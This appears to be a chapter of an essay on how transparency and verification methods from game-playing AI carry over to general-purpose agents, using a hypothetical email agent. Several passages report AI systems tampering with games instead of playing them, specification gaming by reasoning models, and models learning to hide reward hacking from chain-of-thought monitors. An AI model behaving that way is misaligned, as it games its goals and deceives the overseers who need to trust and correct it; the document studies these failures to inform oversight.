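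The finished player moved first and won every game against three opponents that use alpha-beta search. It played ten games against one of them. The other two always repeat the same game, so the results against them amount to one win each. The model checker could not cover the full game, so Berzack and Katz fixed six openings and proved that the player wins from each whatever the opponent does. They acknowledge that it may still lose from other positions. Whoever moves first in Connect Four can always win with perfect play, so any such loss would mean the program had made a mistake.

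### Readable code without an author

Code from a language model restores much of what designers lost with networks. Lou and colleagues print part of a written Minesweeper policy, which contains this line:

```
total_mines_on_board = 10
```

According to a comment above it, this is a common number for a board of that size. The policy uses the number to estimate the risk of squares far from any clue. A reader can see that the number is a guess, compare it with the game's settings and change it. The policy sometimes picks at random between equally good squares, but a tester who uses the same random seed can replay any game exactly.

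Editing works too, within limits. Ahmed and colleagues wrote programs for the game *Flappy Bird* in the same way and then changed the game's physics. Several changes made no difference. When a program failed, they could often restore it by adjusting only its numbers. This didn't work when they reversed gravity, because the program would have needed different logic.

Generated code still lacks an author who knows why each line is there. There may be nobody who can explain why the Pong program looks five steps ahead rather than four. Hand-coded players also had numbers like this, such as the 76 for knights in Stockfish's king-safety formula, but someone had decided that the formula needed a term for knights and could defend that decision. Comments in generated code may look like such a defence, but the same model wrote them, and they can be as wrong as the code. A model asked about a line later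 has only the code and comments to go on, unless someone kept the record from when it was written.

Knowing why a piece of code is there matters most when somebody changes the program. In Code to Control, the revisions that lowered the score sometimes replaced logic that had been working. A programmer who remembered why that logic was there would have been less likely to remove it. Berzack and Katz avoided much of this problem by deciding on each scenario before the model wrote it, so people knew what every piece was for. But this took them a lot of time and required a good understanding of Connect Four.

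Someone also has to read the code. Gallego asked another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to cheat in the apple games, and it found five ways for a policy to tamper with the game while it was running. These raised the reward by up to 59 times and also improved the measures of equality and sustainability. A tester who looked only at the results would have mistaken the tampering for progress, even though the tampering code was in plain Python. Gallego found no sign of cheating in the ordinary experiments.

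## Which of these methods carry over to general-purpose AI?

Games have exactly known rules, a closed list of legal actions and a complete definition of winning, all of which most other work lacks. Nearly every method for inspecting, predicting or correcting a game-playing AI uses at least one of these. Without them, designers of general-purpose AI can still block particular actions and write readable code for routine tasks. But they have much more trouble proving that a system will do its job well, because they can't say exactly what doing it well means.

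Suppose a company lets a language model manage its email. The model reads incoming messages, answers customers, passes invoices to the accounts department and arranges meetings.

### What the email agent lacks

A chess program can compute the position after any move, even one nobody has played, but no program can compute how an angry customer will respond to an apology. Even years of a company's correspondence contain only replies to messages its staff sent, so they don't show how a customer would have replied to a different message.

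A chess position has about 30 legal moves, and a program can list them all. The email agent might have four commands (send, forward, file and delete), but it can send any text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 different 100-word messages, compared with Shannon's 10^120 lines of play in chess. Most of these messages are gibberish, but nobody can list the harmful ones. In a 2025 study, researchers set reasoning models, which write out their working before they act, to beat a chess engine. Some tampered with the game instead of playing it, which a program limited to a list of legal moves could not do.

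Checkmate settles who has won a chess game, but the company has no such test for good email. It might instead reward the agent for the share of complaints it closes within a day. The agent could then close complaints without solving them, or promise refunds that the company doesn't owe. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on a measure in a way its designers did not intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found it in models from all the frontier AI companies. Training models to reason with reinforcement learning increased it substantially, and models that reasoned for longer exploited the tests more often. Standard countermeasures applied while the models were in use did not fully eliminate it. In most of the test environments, however, at least one model seldom cheated, so the tasks did not force models to cheat.

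### What each method can still do

| Method | What it used in games | What it can do for the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation into a program | Named inputs, such as the height of the ball | Make the sorting of messages readable, but not the writing of replies |
| Behaviour tree around a network | A hand-written controller that always succeeds | Pass a message to a person |
| Shield | A rule that a program can check before each action | Block some messages |
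| Model checking | A list of every reachable state | Check the hand-written code around the agent |
| Code from a language model | A rulebook or recorded games to test against | Handle routine cases that someone can fully describe |
| Test matches | Wins, draws and losses | Compare two versions on a measure that someone has to choose |

The shield is the easiest to transfer. The company could forbid the agent to send any file labelled "confidential" to an outside address. A short program can check the label and the address before each message leaves, so the rule holds whatever the network has learned, just as the rule against early passing did for KataGo. But the rule doesn't protect the file's contents, because the agent could still copy a paragraph into the message. A filter that looked for copied sentences would miss a paraphrase. The company could ask a second language model whether the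 text reveals a secret, but then the shield would be a network whose mistakes nobody can list in advance, and the company could no longer guarantee that it works.

Sprague and Ögren's safety proof for behaviour trees assumes that no controller can cross the buffer zone around a dangerous state in a single step. An AI agent can break this assumption by sending one email to the wrong person, because no emergency controller can recall the message. A company can create a buffer zone by holding every outgoing message for ten minutes, which gives a person or program time to stop it. The proof also requires a hand-written controller that always reaches the goal. The nearest substitute is to leave the message for an employee, which works only while employees have time to read what the agent leaves them.

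Distillation would work for part of the job. A decision tree could imitate how the agent sorts messages, using tests such as "the invoice is for more than 5,000 euros". But a test such as "the customer is angry" would need a neural network to classify the message. Someone reading the tree would know what that test was supposed to mean, but not why a particular message had passed it.

A language model could also write a program that simulates customers, the way Gemini wrote the rules of card games. The company could test the simulation against old letters, but the test could miss a rare rule, such as a duty to keep documents once a lawsuit begins, just as testing missed one in the chess-like game. The company also has no trusted version of the customers to supply the correct answers. The drone proof would be even harder to copy, because its table had a row for every possible input.

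Ordinary code carries over best where the company can describe the task completely. A language model could write a program that forwards an invoice if its number matches an order and the amounts agree. An accountant could check that program and ask for a change. Moving each such task into code leaves fewer decisions to the network. But people usually want a general-purpose agent to handle the messages that nobody has written a rule for.

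### Swapping the goal

A programmer can change the goal of a hand-coded search program by replacing the scoring function and leaving the search alone. For example, if White has two moves and Black has two replies to each, the program can score the resulting positions by material, as in Shannon's formula, or by the number of pawns White has left.

| White's move | Black's reply | Material score | White's pawns |
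|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +4 | 5 |
| A | 2 | +1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | −7 | 7 |
| B | 2 | +2 | 6 |

With the material score, A is worth +1 and B is worth −7, so minimax search plays A. With the pawn count, A is worth 4 and B is worth 6, so the same search plays B. The programmer has changed the program's goal by changing one function.

Even here, the swap has a side effect. The search now calculates Black's replies as if Black wanted to take White's pawns, so it predicts reply 2 after B. A real opponent trying to win would choose reply 1. A modern engine has more parts that depend on the old goal. Stockfish skips moves that look bad for winning, and endgame tables record wins, draws and losses, so an engine that collected pawns would need new skipping rules and new tables.

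John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2022 that people could make the same kind of swap inside a trained network. His post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* complains that other researchers describe an overcomplicated alignment scheme and then add that it would work better with great interpretability tools, meaning tools for working out what a network computes. He suggests using such tools directly, to "retarget the search". The proposal rests on two assumptions. Training has to produce a general-purpose search inside the network, one that takes a goal as an input and looks for ways to reach it. The network also has to contain a concept that would make a good goal, such as what its user intends. Developers would then

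1. find the network's internal concept of what the user intends;
2. find the search, and the place where it takes in its goal;
3. rewire the network so that the search takes that concept as its goal.

For the email agent, this would replace "close complaints" with "do what the company wants". Developers wouldn't have to write a complete definition of good email, because the network would supply the concept. They would only have to recognise it and connect it properly.

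The maze experiment by Mini and colleagues comes closest to a working example, though their edits worked better in some parts of the maze than in others. When Leela forgot checkmates, other parts of the network had overridden its look-ahead. If that also happened in the email agent, developers could retarget the search perfectly and still get the wrong reply.

A network may also contain no search worth retargeting. Searching takes more computation than following learned habits, and training favours methods that get good results with limited computation. A network that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. If the email agent considers ten replies, the result depends mainly on which ten it generates. Training to close complaints may have taught it to generate ten ways to close a complaint, and with a new goal it would only pick whichever of those best fits that goal.

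Wentworth expects the search to generate shortcuts for each new goal or to use ones that suit many goals. For example, checking a customer's order history helps whether the agent's goal is to solve the complaint or merely close it. This answers part of the objection, but the Stockfish example suggests that a system built to perform one task well will also have shortcuts that suit only that task. How much general-purpose networks differ from Stockfish in this respect is an open empirical question.

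Another difficulty is that a network with the wrong goal might hide it from the interpretability tools. Developers could retarget the search early in training, before the network was capable of this, but at that stage it might not have learned a usable concept of what people want. The proposal also needs nearly complete tools, because developers can't safely redirect a search procedure if they have found only half of it. Monitoring can work with less complete tools, since a monitor that detects only one thing, such as whether the agent is processing a password, can still raise an alarm.

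### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues took a different route in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want developers to prove limits on what a system can do to the world, much as engineers check a drone controller. Their approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its environment;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
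- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a comparable assurance such as an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The result has to be a quantitative guarantee, so passing a large number of tests would not be enough. Suppose the company will accept a 1% chance per year that the email agent leaks a customer's medical details, and the agent sends 250,000 messages a year. The verifier would have to show that the chance for each message is at most about

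0.01 / 250,000 = 0.00000004

or one in 25 million. Ordinary testing could hardly establish such a small number, which is one reason to want a proof.

The world model and the specification are the hard parts. For the drone, the world was a grid and the requirement was to avoid certain squares. The effects of an email depend on who reads it, what they already know and whom they tell. Even a perfect proof is worth no more than its world model. If ε is the proved limit on the chance of a violation, and δ is the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, then all the developers can conclude is

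chance of a violation ≤ ε + δ

With ε at one in a million and δ at 1%, the total is still slightly above 1%. Improving the proof hardly changes it.

Dalrymple and colleagues say a world model doesn't have to be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. For example, a verifier can guarantee that no message contains a card number without information about the recipient. Developers who are unsure how the world behaves can use several world models, or include more outcomes than could really occur. The water-tank shield, for example, allowed for a range of inflows.

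A tank loses little by being this cautious. For email, a model that lets recipients react in any way has to include one who reads a polite reply and does something terrible. If the specification forbids that outcome, the only safe agent is one that sends nothing. To avoid this, someone has to rule out some human reactions as impossible or assign them probabilities, and there is no reliable formula for either. The approach therefore looks practical for harms visible in the message or payment itself, but much less practical for harms such as misleading or manipulating the reader.

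Experience with software supports the worry about specifications. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right model and stating the right property. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in this being difficult, but their examples come from other people's tests. In one, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used data store. Claude returned essentially the model from a paper about Etcd's underlying algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with the actual program. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the code.

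Another example shows how a proof can be valid but useless. Researchers gave a translation tool a deliberately false step, "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51", to turn into formal mathematics. The correct result is 9 × 5 = 45. The tool's translation treated x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and any conclusion follows from a premise that is never true, so the false step became provable. A company could make the same mistake with the requirement "every message labelled confidential stays inside the company". If nobody labels any messages, the requirement always holds but protects nothing.

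These failures happened when language models wrote the formal statements, and careful people can do better. Tolmach and Klaus point to seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. Its developers have a machine-checked proof that the code does exactly what its specification says for every input. But the specification took experts years of work, even though engineers can state precisely what the program should do. For models that can be run, Tolmach and Klaus suggest a partial check that takes less work: giving the model and the real program the same generated inputs and comparing the results. That works for a data store, but the company can't check a model of its customers this way because it can't rerun their behavior.

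Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares software to a car. The engine has a definition of working correctly, but there is no mathematical formula for a good seat. The closer software is to the people who use it, the harder it is to define correctness. Correctness is hard to define for most of what the email agent writes, but easier to define for the filter that checks its addresses.

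### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Writing the proofs has become much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Keles reports that Claude wrote a billion lines of proof code.

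The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs and watch for crashes. Libraries often come with small programs for running these tests. For 239 of these programs, Anthropic and Theorem stated the expected result as a mathematical property, that for any input under 64 megabytes the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the Rocq proof checker checked them. Claude also patched bugs it found along the way.

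A separate program, Rocq, checked each proof, so people don't have to trust Claude's reasoning, but they do have to trust the statement that Rocq checked and the model of the computer behind it. That model covers a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, and includes a description of how Linux behaves. Keles praises the choice to verify compiled code because it removes the need to trust a compiler or to model many programming languages. But he considers the remaining assumptions large, and wants people to name the properties they have verified instead of calling the whole program verified. The 123 libraries may have other bugs.

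This project had much of what makes games tractable. A processor's instructions have exact rules, and "does not crash" means the same thing for every program. A neural network also runs on a processor, so developers might one day prove in this way that no message can crash the email agent's software, but the proof would not show whether the agent's replies were honest.

Ordinary software has a similar gap. Logic bugs, where a program breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A mail program that sent a private reply to everyone on the list would still meet the standard of the no-crash proofs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (Fleischer et al., 2026) tested four ways of finding such bugs with language models, and the simplest methods worked best. These methods help find mistakes but can't prove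 that none remain.

The report is still encouraging for shields and other hand-written structures. If proofs took weeks instead of years, a company could have them for the separate programs that check addresses, hold messages for ten minutes, and match invoices to orders. The proofs would still hold after the model was retrained.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, which gives supervisors a kind of evidence that game networks do not. If an email agent wrote "closing this complaint will meet the target, although the refund has not gone out", a supervisor could see the problem before the agent sent the message.

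OpenAI researchers tested this kind of supervision in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) by having one language model read another's chain of thought during programming tasks and look for reward hacking, which means earning reward through a shortcut the designers did not intend. Reading the chain of thought could be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. The monitor could also be weaker than the model it watched, as when GPT-4o successfully monitored o3-mini, a stronger reasoner.

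A chain of thought is easier to read than the table that Stockfish's classical evaluation printed, and it covers far more subjects. But the table's rows added up to the score, while a chain of thought has no total to check it against. It can omit something that influenced the network's answer, and it may include a reason that had little influence.

Changing a row of Stockfish's old table changed how the engine played, but training that penalises a language model for what it writes may change the text without changing the model's behaviour. When the OpenAI researchers added the monitor's verdict to the training reward, a little of this training improved the models' behaviour, but too much taught them to hide their intentions while they kept taking shortcuts.

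Google saw a similar effect in a small training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Argon itself.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
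| Words associated with reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was improving. Suppose it took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and that shortcuts increased by the same 26% as the suspicious features. The number left unmentioned would have risen from 112 to about 459, roughly four times as many, while the number mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801. This is only an illustration, because suspicious features are an indirect measure of shortcuts.

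Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run, after Google had hidden the reasoning from the training process. This is fairly strong evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

Avoiding such pressure doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is complete. At the start of Google's run, 11.2% of the shortcuts were already silent. Models also differ in how well they can control what appears in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist. Outsiders often can't read the reasoning itself. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that most of the frontier models it studied provided only a summary of their reasoning or nothing, whereas anyone with a copy of the old Stockfish could print the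 whole table.
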